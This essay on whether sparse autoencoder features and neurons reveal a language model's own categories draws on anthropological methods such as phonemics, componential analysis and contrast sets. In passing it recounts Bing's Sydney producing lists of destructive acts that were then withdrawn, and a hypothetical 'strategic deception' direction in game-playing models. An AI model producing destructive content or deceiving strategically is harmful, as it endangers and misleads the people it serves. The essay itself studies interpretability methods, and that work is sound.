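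Asking only whether training produced a distinction would not avoid these difficulties, because a model may not use every distinction that training produces. In an example from the Apollo post, a layer of ten neurons learns to compute an approximation of x², and the next step reads a single direction in their ten-dimensional space. Training also shaped the activity in the other nine dimensions, but nothing later reads it. A model can also use a distinction that training never formed. If a prompt defines a "blick" as an animal whose name ends in a vowel, a capable model can sort animals into blicks and others, although it learned only the general skill of following definitions. Training still explains why a network responds to some differences and ignores others.

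### Features of the activations and features of the model

The Apollo post uses its examples to make a general argument against studying a layer's activations in isolation. It distinguishes features of the activations, which give the shortest description of the activations, from features of the model, which make the model's whole computation simplest to describe, with the fewest connections between one feature and the next. An SAE is designed to find features of the activations, and the post argues that these will often differ from the features of the model.

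Suppose a model represents red squares, blue squares, red circles and blue circles, and its later layers use colour and shape separately. An SAE with four features could learn "red", "blue", "square" and "circle", or one feature for each combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct the activations exactly. If the directions for colour and shape have length 1 and are at right angles, the sparsity penalty for a red square (before multiplying by λ) is 1 + 1 = 2 with separate features and √2, about 1.41, with a single "red square" feature. The SAE will therefore learn the combinations, even though the model uses colour and shape separately.

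Changing the penalty does not solve the problem, because the model need not use the sparser description. When three features from each of two groups are active together, describing the activation takes six components or nine pairs, so a well-tuned SAE will use the components. The model might still use the pairs because they suit some later computation.

Readers of the post replied that researchers can sort out the features afterwards by editing each one and checking whether the output changes as expected. One reader also thought the red-square problem was harmless, because the effects of "red square" and "red circle" together account for everything that "red" does. Since the model "thinks in its own language", this reader argued, the analyst's job is to translate. The Apollo researchers answered that single neurons would pass the same test. They said that neurons represent the activations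 perfectly and that every feature of the model is some combination of neurons, but that the whole task is to find the right combinations. They also agreed that their argument is not conclusive, which is why the title includes "may be".

Phonemics partly supports the readers, since linguists also record sounds first and test for contrasts later. This works because the phonetic record makes finer distinctions than any language uses, so every contrast between phonemes appears in it somewhere. An SAE does not guarantee this, as the London boroughs missing from Templeton and colleagues' largest dictionary show. Later testing can remove categories that the model does not use but cannot add ones that the dictionary lacks. The Apollo argument is therefore stronger against treating a dictionary as a complete inventory of the model's categories than against any particular feature in it.

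### From a label to the model's category

Anyone who takes a feature's label as the name of one of the model's categories is relying, usually without stating it, on an argument with three premises:

1. The model holds its distinctions as sparse directions: each has its own direction, and only a few are active at once.
2. An SAE recovers those directions.
3. The label describes what each direction does in the model.

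If all three hold, the label names a category of the model's own.

*The strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* describes a strong form of the premise about sparse directions, in which a feature is a linear direction with a specific function and any mechanism in the model breaks down usefully into such features. A single clear exception would refute this, and position in a text may be one. GPT-2 represents each token's position in a passage, and these positions lie along a curve. According to the Apollo post, an SAE trained on the activations entering GPT-2's first layer divides the curve into segments, each with its own feature. A phonetician could likewise divide the range between two vowels anywhere, while speakers of a given language divide it at particular points. GPT-2 might have dividing points of its own, but an SAE that only reconstructs activations has no way to find them.

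A weaker form, that activations are largely sums of a few directions, has better support. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a survey, compares how much a larger dictionary helps on real activations and on random noise. The remaining error scales roughly as the dictionary's size to the power −0.26 for GPT-2 and −0.04 for noise, so doubling the dictionary removes about 16% of the error for GPT-2 but only 3% for noise. The survey also discusses a proposal that activations contain a dense part that no sparse dictionary will capture, though nobody has identified such a part in a trained model. Networks with random weights also give sparse structure, so some of GPT-2's advantage over noise may come from the text rather than from how the model organises its distinctions. The weaker form is probably true of much of what a model represents, but it does not justify treating every feature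 as one of the model's units.

If the premise about sparse directions held exactly, it could help prove the next premise. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, if activations have a sparse dictionary, no other dictionary is equally economical. The theory predicts that features of small SAEs persist in larger ones, and that SAEs trained on different data learn overlapping features. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes older theorems with a similar conclusion, but explains that real activations break their assumptions because features tend to occur together. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that when two features always appear together, no method that only reconstructs activations can reliably separate them without further assumptions.

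Korznikov and colleagues tested recovery in a setting where the first premise was true by design. They generated artificial activations of 100 numbers, each combining about 20 of 3,200 known directions, and gave each SAE exactly 3,200 features. When some directions were much more common than others, as in real text, three of the four SAE designs recovered only 7–9% of the directions, nearly all among the most common, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the activations. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When all the directions were equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, while BatchTopK, a similar design, recovered three of the 3,200. Recovery depends heavily on the design of the SAE. Dictionaries trained on the same real model from different random starting points also often differ.

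Even a proof that there is only one best dictionary would not make its features the model's own. It would ensure that all analysts arrive at the same description, as Salovesh's phoneticians did, and such agreement makes a good etic record. In the red-square case, every SAE could learn the same four combinations while the model still used colour and shape separately.

### Where the unit and the label can fail

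The premise about labels can fail separately from the other two. A feature may be one of the model's own units but have a wrong label, or a label may accurately describe a unit that the model does not use. In the table, a label fits if it correctly describes what the feature responds to or does.

| | Fitting label | Misfitting label |
|---|---|---|
| Native unit | "Golden Gate Bridge": strong firing nearly always means the bridge, and turning the feature up makes Claude bring the bridge into its answers | "citation numbers": the feature fires just before the token "8" |
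| Imposed unit | "vegetables": the feature fires on that word in a network with random weights | "Polite expressions of gratitude": the feature fires on the letters "cou" in a network with random weights |

The upper row is provisional. The Golden Gate experiment shows what the feature does when amplified, and Lin's evidence for "say 8" is about which token comes next, not what happens without the feature. Both features are reasonable candidates for native units, but the stricter test of use would have to compare them with other directions.

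The "gratitude" label comes from Heap and colleagues. The passages on which the feature fired include the French words "Parcourez" and "Découvrir" and the English word "couple", but nobody in them thanks anyone. The label still scored 0.946, almost as high as the accurate label "vegetables", so the score did not distinguish a label that fit from one that didn't. A score based only on predicting where a feature fires also cannot show whether a category is the model's own or the analyst's, because the feature would fire in the same places whether or not the model used it.

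### Objections to looking for native categories

A model can have native categories under Pike's criterion even though it has no point of view, because the criterion requires only a system that responds to some differences and not to others. Harris's assent test does need an informant with opinions. Jones, Satran and Satyanarayan (2024) take an approach to meaning similar to Pike's in *Toward Cultural Interpretability*, arguing that a chatbot can take an active part in making meaning even without intentions or other inner states. They propose "cultural interpretability", a field that would join linguistic anthropology to the study of how language models represent links between language and culture. The paper is the closest earlier work connecting anthropology to this kind of research.

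Jones and colleagues' main example is a 2023 conversation between the journalist Kevin Roose and Sydney, the chatbot in Microsoft's Bing. When Roose asked for its internal code name, the chatbot refused, apologised and gave a reason, as theories of politeness predict people will do to soften an unwelcome reply. Later it produced lists of destructive acts, and the lists suddenly disappeared. Roose called this a "safety override", while Jones and colleagues prefer "repair", the technical term for correcting trouble in a conversation. Both are observers' terms, and a transcript cannot show whether the system itself uses either category. Anthropologists can study how a chatbot uses language without assuming that it has a point of view, but they would also need contrast tests to find its native categories.

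For common concepts, it is fair to start by assuming that a model trained on human text has human categories, and that a sensible English label is roughly right. But humans have many overlapping categories, and training keeps only what helps to predict the next token, so some of the model's categories can be unfamiliar, such as a feature for "say 8". Even where the model has a version of a human category, its boundaries may differ, just as some Spanish speakers who learn English treat the vowels in "beat" and "bit" as one, although they hear the same speech as everyone around them. An analyst therefore cannot conclude that a particular feature tracks a category such as deception just because the training text contained it.

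The most serious objection is Harris's view that a category need only predict, whether or not the people or the model would recognise it. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, make a modern case for this view, though not in Harris's terms. They accept that SAEs do poorly when the researcher already knows the concept. In a test with 113 classification tasks, SAE features added nothing to ordinary probes, and in another study, prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than SAEs did. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are useful for discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for. For example, given thousands of headlines and the number of readers each attracted, an SAE can suggest which concepts predict readers' interest.

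The objection succeeds for headlines, because the researcher wants to understand readers and uses the language model only as an instrument. A concept that predicts clicks is valuable whether or not the model uses it. But Peng and colleagues also recommend SAEs for discovering which concepts a language model represents when it adds numbers or plans a line of verse. In those cases the researcher is studying the model itself, and a label that only predicts when a feature fires does not show which concepts the model represents. A surprising category is not necessarily the model's own either. Templeton and colleagues value dictionary learning because it can reveal abstractions in the model that researchers did not predict, but an SAE could also surprise them with a feature that is not the model's own category, such as a segment of a curve or a "red square".

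Harris also required more than predicting the cases at hand, since his explanation of the missing calves in Kerala had to fit Uttar Pradesh as well. StefanHex describes how a label could fail such a test. An SAE trained on a model's activations while it plays Risk and Civilization finds a direction that predicts "strategic deception" in both games. But the behaviour comes from a broader feature for power dynamics, and the model has no unit for strategic deception. The examples in these games just happened to lie close together. An analyst who watched only the "strategic deception" direction would miss deception that the power-dynamics feature produced in other settings.

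## Why different dictionaries give different categories

Researchers cannot easily check directly whether an SAE recovers a real language model's own units, but they can compare SAEs with each other. If two dictionaries describe the same activations about equally well but contain different features, they cannot both be the model's own set of units. Anthropologists had the same problem in the 1960s, when they tried to work out which distinctions lie behind people's words for their relatives.

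### Many analyses of the same kinship terms

Ward Goodenough, who reclassified the households on Truk, also pioneered componential analysis, a method that defines a group of related words by the attributes that tell them apart. Goodenough's encyclopedia entry *Componential Analysis* gives the example of "uncle", which English speakers use for a father's brother, a mother's sister's husband and several other relatives. Goodenough replaces this list with five attributes. An uncle is male, two steps away in the family tree, outside the direct line of descent, and in a senior generation, and any link by marriage is in that generation. Changing any one attribute calls for another term, such as "aunt" if the sex changes or "nephew" if the generation changes.

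In *Cognition and Componential Analysis* (1964), Robbins Burling, an anthropologist at the University of Michigan, objected that many different sets of attributes can fit the same terms. The words "father", "mother", "son" and "daughter" are enough to see the problem. There are three ways to split them into two pairs:

| | Sex | Generation | Mixed split |
|---|---|---|---|
| father | male | senior | A |
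| mother | female | senior | B |
| son | male | junior | B |
| daughter | female | junior | A |

Any two of these splits give each word a unique combination, so there are three solutions. An English speaker would probably choose sex and generation, but sex and the mixed split work just as well. Changing one attribute at a time, as Goodenough did with "uncle", doesn't favour either pair, because every change produces a different word in both. With sex and generation, changing a father's sex gives "mother" and changing his generation gives "son". With sex and the mixed split, changing his sex gives "daughter" and changing the split gives "son". The two pairs give different results for changing his sex because the analyst's choice of attributes determines what stays fixed.

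The number of solutions grows very quickly. Suppose that there are 2^k terms and k two-way attributes. There are (2^k)! ways to give every term its own combination of values. Swapping the names of an attribute's two values makes no real difference, so this total has to be divided by 2^k, and the order of the attributes makes none either, which removes a further factor of k!:

number of solutions = (2^k)! / (2^k k!)

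The formula gives 3 solutions for four terms, 840 for eight and about 54 billion for sixteen. It counts only the analyses that use the fewest possible attributes. Other anthropologists had noticed that other analyses were possible, but Burling knew of nobody who had considered how many.

Most of the 54 billion look contrived, like the split that puts fathers with daughters, but Goodenough's own analysis of kinship terms from Moala, an island in Fiji, depends on an attribute that looks just as odd. A Moalan man uses one term for both his sister and his father's brother's daughter, and another for his mother's brother's daughter. Goodenough found that the terms follow from counting certain sex differences and marriages along the chain of relatives and checking whether the total is odd or even. A father and his brother are the same sex, so the count is zero, which is even. A mother and her brother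 differ, so the count is one, which is odd. Anthropologists had usually explained such terminologies by a division of society into two intermarrying halves, but Moala has no such halves.

Goodenough also gives a reason to think that Moalans could use the odd-even rule. Two people with a relative in common don't have to trace the whole chain between them, because an even relation of an even relation is even, an odd of an odd is even, and a mixture is odd. This doesn't prove that Moalans follow the rule.

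### Structural and psychological reality

The anthropologists Anthony Wallace and John Atkins had distinguished structural reality from psychological reality in 1960. An analysis has structural reality if it assigns the right term to every relative, and psychological reality if it also matches the distinctions speakers make when they choose a term. All three solutions for "father", "mother", "son" and "daughter" have structural reality, but we cannot tell from the terms alone which of them, if any, has psychological reality. Burling still thought componential analysis had some value, but not as a way of discovering how people think.

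Dell Hymes and Charles Frake replied in the same journal. Burling was unimpressed by simple examples such as telling coins from bills or books from magazines, and asked for a full analysis of something other than kinship or pronouns, perhaps American folk names for trees. He said that an analysis that allowed no alternatives would prove him wrong.

The wider work of Hymes and Frake suggests two better answers. Appell quotes Frake's view that an ethnographer is looking for the rules by which people construct and interpret socially appropriate messages. Such an ethnographer has much more evidence than a list of terms, including what people say in a given situation and what they treat as a mistake. Hymes admired Roman Jakobson's theory of distinctive features, in which all languages draw their sound contrasts from one small set of features. A similar set of attributes for meaning would rule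 out most of Burling's solutions.

Wierzbicka (1987), in *Kinship semantics*, later took up the idea of a common stock and argued that analysts can find the psychologically real meanings of kinship terms by defining them only with words that have counterparts in every language. This may well reduce the number of solutions, but if only one remained, that would be partly because of the vocabulary the analyst allowed. More data about the speakers would be stronger evidence. Sanday, in *The "Psychological Reality" of American-English Kinship Terms*, gave people two tasks with kinship terms, inferred from the results how people store the terms in memory, and compared this with the componential model. Two analyses that fit the same terms equally well may predict different results on such tasks.

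The alternatives usually have something in common. According to Goodenough, rival models of one kinship terminology tend to agree on the broadest divisions, such as the number of generations between two relatives, and to differ on finer ones. Dictionaries for language models also agree in part, and researchers have measured how much.

### The same model with a different random seed

An SAE's training starts from random weights, which a computer generates from a number called a seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs that differed only in their seeds. Both had 32,768 features and were trained on the same layer of Pythia 160M, a small open model, with the same 8 billion tokens in the same order.

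Feature 12 in one dictionary has no connection with feature 12 in the other, so Paulo and Belrose first had to pair up the features. They measured the cosine similarity between features, which is 1 when two directions coincide and 0 when they are at right angles, and used an algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. They did this once for the rules that determine when features fire and once for the directions that features add to the reconstruction. A feature counted as shared if it got the same partner both times, with a similarity of at least 0.7, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 46 degrees.

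By this fairly generous standard, the two SAEs shared only 42% of their features. A larger pair, trained on activations from Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 features each, shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia. On average, about 35% of an SAE's features had no counterpart in any of the other eight, and the trend suggested that this share would never fall to zero, however many more SAEs they trained.

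The unshared features often had good labels. One label, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", scored 0.865. That feature's closest available partner in the other dictionary had a similarity of 0.10 and a label about characters inside longer words. An analyst with only the first dictionary might have reported that Pythia has a category for countries in Supreme Court citations, while an analyst with only the second would have had no reason to suspect it. But shared features had better labels on average, and some pairs had nearly the same one. For example, both dictionaries had a feature for percent signs.

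In Paulo and Belrose's experiments, SAEs agreed less as dictionaries grew and more with longer training. SAEs with the standard sparsity penalty agreed more than TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller dictionaries with that penalty had found over 90% of features in common. But higher agreement does not necessarily mean greater accuracy. When Korznikov and colleagues tested four designs on artificial data, TopK recovered more of the known directions than the other three.

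Burling's solutions all fit the terms perfectly, whereas some of these dictionaries may be worse than others, because an SAE's training can stop at any of many local optima, where no small adjustment reduces the loss. A model could therefore have a unique best dictionary that training rarely finds. Paulo and Belrose's result doesn't rule this out, but it means that an analyst who has trained one SAE cannot assume that its features are the ones the model uses. They recommend treating a dictionary as a useful way of dividing up the activations rather than a universal list of features.

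### Larger dictionaries

If small dictionaries are too coarse, a larger one might come closer to the model's units. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested this idea in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic (no unit breaks down into smaller ones).

To test completeness, Leask and colleagues compared SAEs of different sizes using a method they call stitching. They added a feature from a larger SAE to a smaller one and checked whether the reconstruction improved. If it did, the feature carried information the smaller SAE had missed. If the reconstruction got worse, the smaller SAE already had that information and the reconstruction now included it twice, so the feature could only replace existing ones. They used eight SAEs for GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 features, and two for Gemma 2 2B.

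The larger SAEs contained both kinds of feature, so the smaller ones were incomplete, which fits the comparison with a microscope. But some replacement features each resembled several features in the smaller SAE, so the larger dictionary had also combined units that the smaller one kept separate. The sparsity penalty encourages this combining, as in the red-square example.

Leask and colleagues then looked for parts inside the features. They trained another SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the directions in a trained SAE. A feature for Einstein broke down into features for scientists, Germany and famous people, among others. Many of these parts resembled features in smaller SAEs.

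This result counts against calling large dictionaries atomic, but it doesn't show whether the model uses "Einstein" as a unit. The meta-SAE has its own size and sparsity penalty, so its parts are also one description among several. Goodenough could define "uncle" by five attributes, but English speakers may use the word without assembling them first. A model's later layers might likewise respond to the Einstein direction as a whole. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise researchers to try several dictionary sizes and pick the one that suits the task, which is sensible for an instrument but makes the resulting categories partly the researcher's own.

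### Why a feature for S skips "short"

When dictionaries differ, it is hard to say which one is wrong. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied the first letter of a word, a property that let them check a single dictionary against the facts. They prompted Gemma-2-2B with lines such as "tartan has the first letter: T" and recorded its activations on the word it had to spell. They trained a probe for each letter and looked for the SAE feature that best matched that probe.

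One SAE for Gemma's third layer had a feature, 6510, that seemed to mean "starts with S". It fired on most words that start with S but not on "short", even though Gemma can spell "short" and the probe correctly classified it as starting with S. Feature 1085 fired instead. Viewed on its own, that feature would have looked like one for the word "short" in its various forms.

The sparsity penalty causes this, by the same arithmetic as in the red-square example. When the word "short" appears, the activation contains a direction for "starts with S" and another for "short". Representing both with separate features incurs a penalty of 2, while one combined feature incurs about 1.41. The combined feature also causes no error, because "short" always starts with S, so it has the lower loss. The general "starts with S" feature is still useful for "snake" and "sister", so the SAE keeps it but stops it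 from firing on "short". Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption.

Researchers reproduced absorption with four artificial directions. When the directions occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four perfectly. The researchers then changed the data so that one direction appeared only together with another, more general one. The SAE's feature for the general direction stopped firing whenever the specific direction was present. They also proved that absorption lowers the SAE's training loss in this case.

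In Gemma, the direction of feature 1085 contained only about a fifth as much "starts with S" as the direction of feature 6510. But feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short" as feature 6510 did on other words, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". When Chanin and colleagues switched off feature 1085, Gemma's preference for S over other letters dropped far more than when they switched off any other feature. They then removed the "starts with S" part from the feature's direction and repeated the test. This time, switching the feature off made no significant difference.

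Gemma therefore relies on the "starts with S" direction when it spells "short", and the exception comes from the SAE. Labelling feature 6510 "words that start with S, except short" would describe more accurately when it fires, but would match the distinction Gemma uses less closely. The researchers supplied the direction by training the probe on known first letters, and might never have noticed the gap without it. An analyst looking for an unfamiliar category has no such probe to compare with the SAE's features.

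Absorption occurred in every SAE that Chanin and colleagues tested, including hundreds of published ones for language models. Changing the size or sparsity sometimes reduced it but did not eliminate it. Language has many specific categories that imply general ones, as "sparrow" implies "bird", so absorption can also let an SAE use fewer active features for many categories besides first letters.

### Different features in the same subspace

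The disagreement between seeds may be less serious than the percentages suggest. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2 with different seeds. For each feature in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs had a feature with a similarity of at least 0.7. Most features either came back in nearly every run or hardly ever did, and the average was about 75%. (They compared only the features' directions, and let several features share a partner, so this figure is not directly comparable with Paulo and Belrose's 42%.)

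Gerasimov and colleagues called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of the runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. Unstable features fired less than half as often, so the researchers removed four times as many of them as stable ones. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to GPT-2's predictions. The word "substring" appeared in 38.9% of the labels for unstable features and 11.3% of those for stable ones, while "phrase" appeared in 4.1% and 32.0%, respectively. GPT-5 classified features as stable or unstable from their labels alone with 88% accuracy.

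Each run's unstable features lay mostly within a subspace, a region with fewer dimensions than the whole activation space. This subspace was much the same across runs, but each run divided it into features differently. The similarity suggests that the unstable features were not just noise.

A small example shows how two dictionaries can agree on a region without sharing a single feature. In three dimensions, one dictionary might have the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). Another might have these:

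- (−1, 2, 2)/3
- (2, −1, 2)/3
- (2, 2, −1)/3

The directions in each set have length 1 and are at right angles to each other, and both sets span the same three-dimensional space. But the similarity between directions from different sets is always −1/3 or 2/3, so the two dictionaries have no features in common by the usual threshold of 0.7. If the activations fill the region evenly, nothing in the data favours either set. Similarly, the same four words can be described using axes for sex and generation, or for sex and the father-and-daughter split.

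The result is encouraging for stable features, but some caution is needed about the subspaces because they are large. The unstable features' subspace had an effective size of about 60% of the full activation space, compared with 80% for the stable features, and any two subspaces that large would overlap a good deal by chance. Gerasimov and colleagues found stronger evidence when they trained a classifier to recognise unstable directions in one run and it did almost as well on the directions from other runs.

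A reproducible subspace is at best a partial answer for someone reading labels. It suggests that the model represents something in that region, but the labels belong to individual features, which change from one seed to the next. Gerasimov and colleagues also built new SAEs from the features that recurred most often, and these reconstructed the activations nearly as well as ordinary SAEs. This is a practical way to remove much of the seed's influence, but it would not remove mistakes that every run makes. Absorption is probably one of these, because it lowers the penalty whatever the seed.

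### The case for neurons

Another way to avoid arbitrary dictionaries is to use the model's neurons instead of training a dictionary. Each layer of a language model includes a block called an MLP, which contains neurons. The MLP computes one number for each neuron, multiplies it by that neuron's fixed direction, and adds the result to the activation passed to later layers. Once the model has been trained, its set of neurons doesn't depend on any further seed or choice of size. SAEs became popular because single neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts, but several studies from 2026 dispute this.

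Arora, Wu and colleagues found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as SAE features for tracing how a model produces an output. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026). Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles", and estimates that about 90% of the poles in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs.

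Cammarata helped make the original case for superposition. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in an image model where a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They thought the network was storing "car" there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now reports that no later neuron uses that combination, which by Pike's criterion is a good reason not to count it as one of the network's units. He thinks most neurons that seem to mix concepts started with one concept and spread to related ones. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". A labeller that saw only the finished neuron might have called the combination arbitrary.

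The companion paper *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) tests Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model in which a router sends each token to a few specialised groups of neurons. When Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2% of the activations in the chosen groups for every token, the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. AI agents then experimented on individual neurons and wrote descriptions of them. Given a neuron's description, a second model could distinguish passages on which the neuron fired from random text with 95% accuracy. The second model could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

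In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers in an Anthropic programme, studied what each neuron adds to the activation as well as what makes it fire. In about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers.

Their opening example is a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that fires for John the Ripper, a password-cracking tool, and for the author of the fourth Gospel. In both cases it adds the name "John", though the passages alone make it look like a typical neuron that fires for unrelated topics. An existing label, written by a language model from the passages where the neuron fires, does not mention John.

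The difference between software and scripture doesn't matter at this point in the model because both lead to the same result, as a Scottish r and a London r do. The label failed because it sorted the passages by topic, as an outside reader would.

### Objections to the neuron basis

The post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) questions how far Goodfire's sparsity result extends. It measures how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per token for its loss to rise by no more than 2.9%. Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, while the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The model that Goodfire tested also has a group of neurons that process every token, which Tigges and colleagues left untouched. Including that group raises the share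 that the model keeps under Goodfire's rule from about 8% to about 18%.

Neurons may still be the right units even if many are active, since the model may have more categories of its own than people can read. But the more neurons are active, the less likely a category of interest is to correspond to just one. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, though most of those neurons represent concepts related to the fact. A label on one of them would then describe something that contributes to the fact rather than the fact itself.

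inneratom-ai also found that some of the apparent neatness may come from the router. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked selective when judged on the tokens that the router sent them. When a simple clustering method sorted the tokens instead, the neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the order was in the sorting. The post doesn't extend this conclusion to the model Goodfire tested, where the choice of neurons depends less on which token is being processed.

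*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) raises a concern about the choice of prompts. Researchers want to understand a model's internals partly to predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. A label that predicts when a neuron fires on ordinary text may not hold in those situations, and using neurons instead of SAE features does not fix this.

A more basic objection is that being part of the network doesn't make neurons the model's own categories. Every speaker has vocal cords, but anatomy doesn't determine which vocal-cord movements distinguish words in a given language. A network with random weights also has neurons, and they respond to text without having learned anything from it. The strongest evidence for neurons therefore comes from studying what they do, by switching them off, tracing which later neurons use their output, and reading what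 they add.

### Whether a neuron's label escapes the problem

Studying a single neuron avoids the choices that go into a dictionary, but its label still depends on choices about evidence and wording. The John neuron got a misleading label from the passages on which it fires, and a better one when Shone and Dunlap looked at its output. They read that output with the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change inside the model would affect what it writes, averaged over many positions in text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, explain that some positions are so noisy that they corrupt the average, and propose a version that discards the worst groups and filters out spurious words. The label "John" is easy to believe because it makes sense of both contexts, but different versions of the lens could suggest different words for a less obvious neuron.

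The analyst also has to decide what counts as one job. Cammarata acknowledges that the 90% figure depends on how much weak firing is included and on whether, for example, similar idioms in two languages count as one job or two. Tigges and colleagues make the same point about calling a neuron's responses a single concept. The analyst must also decide whether to count positive and negative activations separately, which matters for the John neuron because it adds "John" only when its activation is negative.

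Even for a fixed neuron, several labels can fit the same record of firing, much as several analyses fit the same kinship terms. Cammarata describes a neuron for the *Titanic* that also seemed to fire in unrelated places. In many of those unrelated places the next word was "boat", but the labelling tool had looked only at the text before each firing. The labels "the *Titanic*" and "the next word is boat" may predict much the same firing on passages about the ship, but only the second predicts firing just before "boat" in a sentence about a rowing boat on a lake.

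## Testing a label by contrast

A sentence about a rowing boat can decide between the two labels for the *Titanic* neuron, because only one of them predicts that the neuron will fire there. Another hundred passages about the ship would not help, because both labels predict that it will fire on them. The American philosopher W. V. Quine gave the best-known account of this problem in *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist is learning an unknown language when a rabbit runs past and a speaker says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", but the word could also mean "animal", "white" or "food". If all the local rabbits are white, hearing the word used for more rabbits will never show whether it means "rabbit" or "white". The linguist has to point at something white that isn't a rabbit, such as a goat, ask "Gavagai?" and see whether the speaker agrees.

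Most labellers receive only passages on which the feature fires. In Paulo and colleagues' pipeline, the labeller received 40 such passages for a feature. The only examples of where the feature stayed at zero were the unmarked words in those passages. Even a label as broad as "text" would fit all 40.

Forty passages about rabbits are strong evidence that a feature fires only on rabbits, rather than on all animals, if they are a random sample of the passages where it fires. Suppose that a feature fires on every animal, and that one animal passage in a thousand is about rabbits. The chance that 40 randomly chosen passages would all be about rabbits is 1 in 10¹²⁰, so if they all were, the narrower label would be much more likely. But many pipelines pick the passages where the feature fires most strongly. A feature that fires on all animals and slightly more on rabbits would then produce 40 passages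 about rabbits every time.

Quine also described a harder case, in which pointing cannot show whether "gavagai" means rabbit or undetached rabbit parts, because wherever there is one there is the other. He concluded that there is no fact about which translation is right. Similarly, if two labels imply that a feature fires on exactly the same possible inputs, its firing cannot show which label is right, though the labels may still differ over what the feature does to the model's output. If they agree about that too, an analyst can choose between them on style, because nothing the model does could favor one over the other.

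### Minimal pairs

Linguists use minimal pairs to find phonemes, but the method also works for meanings. Harold Conklin, an American anthropologist, analysed the eight pronouns of Hanunóo, a language spoken on the Philippine island of Mindoro. Boster's *Categories and Cognitive Anthropology* presents this as the most perfect example of componential analysis. Each pronoun corresponds to one combination of three yes-or-no properties: whether the group includes the speaker, whether it includes the hearer, and whether it is as small as it can be. Suppose a Hanunóo speaker tells a friend that "we", a party of four, are going to the river. The speaker must use one pronoun if the friend is coming and another if the friend is staying behind. The two cases differ only in whether the group includes the hearer. English uses "we" for both, so an observer who translated the pronouns into English would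 lose the contrast.

An analyst can test a label by writing two texts that differ only in the property it names and checking that the feature fires on one and not the other. The analyst also needs pairs that differ in something else, such as wording or layout, and should check that the feature responds the same way to both texts. Neither kind of pair is enough alone, because a feature that fires on everything passes every test with reworded pairs, and a feature that fires on the word "rabbit" can pass a test that compares a sentence about rabbits with one about goats.

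Automated checks often leave out part of this. The training that He and colleagues used rewards labels whose texts activate the feature. This catches labels like the one about web development but is much less able to catch a label that is too narrow. If the feature with the Dart label also fired on similar code in other languages, texts about Dart would still activate it and the label would receive the full reward.

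Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, added negative examples. A model wrote five sentences that should activate the feature according to its label and five that should not, and the label passed if the feature's average activation was higher on the first five. But the two sets did not have to be similar. If the label is "rabbits" and the second set is about tax law, the label will pass even if the feature responds to animals in general.

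### Question frames and contrast sets

A word's meaning depends partly on what it excludes, which outsiders often guess wrong. Anthropologists therefore used question frames, fixed questions with a slot to fill, such as "Is ___ a kind of ___?" or "What other kinds of ___ are there?" The answers produce contrast sets, groups of terms that exclude one another within a larger category. Frake (1961), in *The diagnosis of disease among the Subanun of Mindanao*, analysed the terms that a people of the southern Philippines use for illness. One of them, *nuka*, can mean skin disease in general or one kind of skin disease, so two people can give the same sore different names without disagreeing about it.

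*Tagalog Concepts of Causality Disease* describes a similar case from elsewhere in the Philippines. The Tagalog word *sakit* covers everything English speakers call disease, as well as broken bones and snake bites. At another level it means pain, as opposed to well-being or general debility. At a third it means a general ache, as opposed to sharp pain or numbness. Whether "disease", "pain" or "ache" is the right translation depends on what *sakit* is being contrasted with.

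Short feature labels leave open what the feature is being contrasted with. "Political" could mean political as opposed to military, or politicians as opposed to policies. An analyst can separate these readings by putting "senator", "general", "banker" and "tax reform" into the sentence "The newspaper wrote about the ___ on Monday" and recording the feature's response to each. If the feature fires on "senator" and not on "tax reform", the label should mention people.

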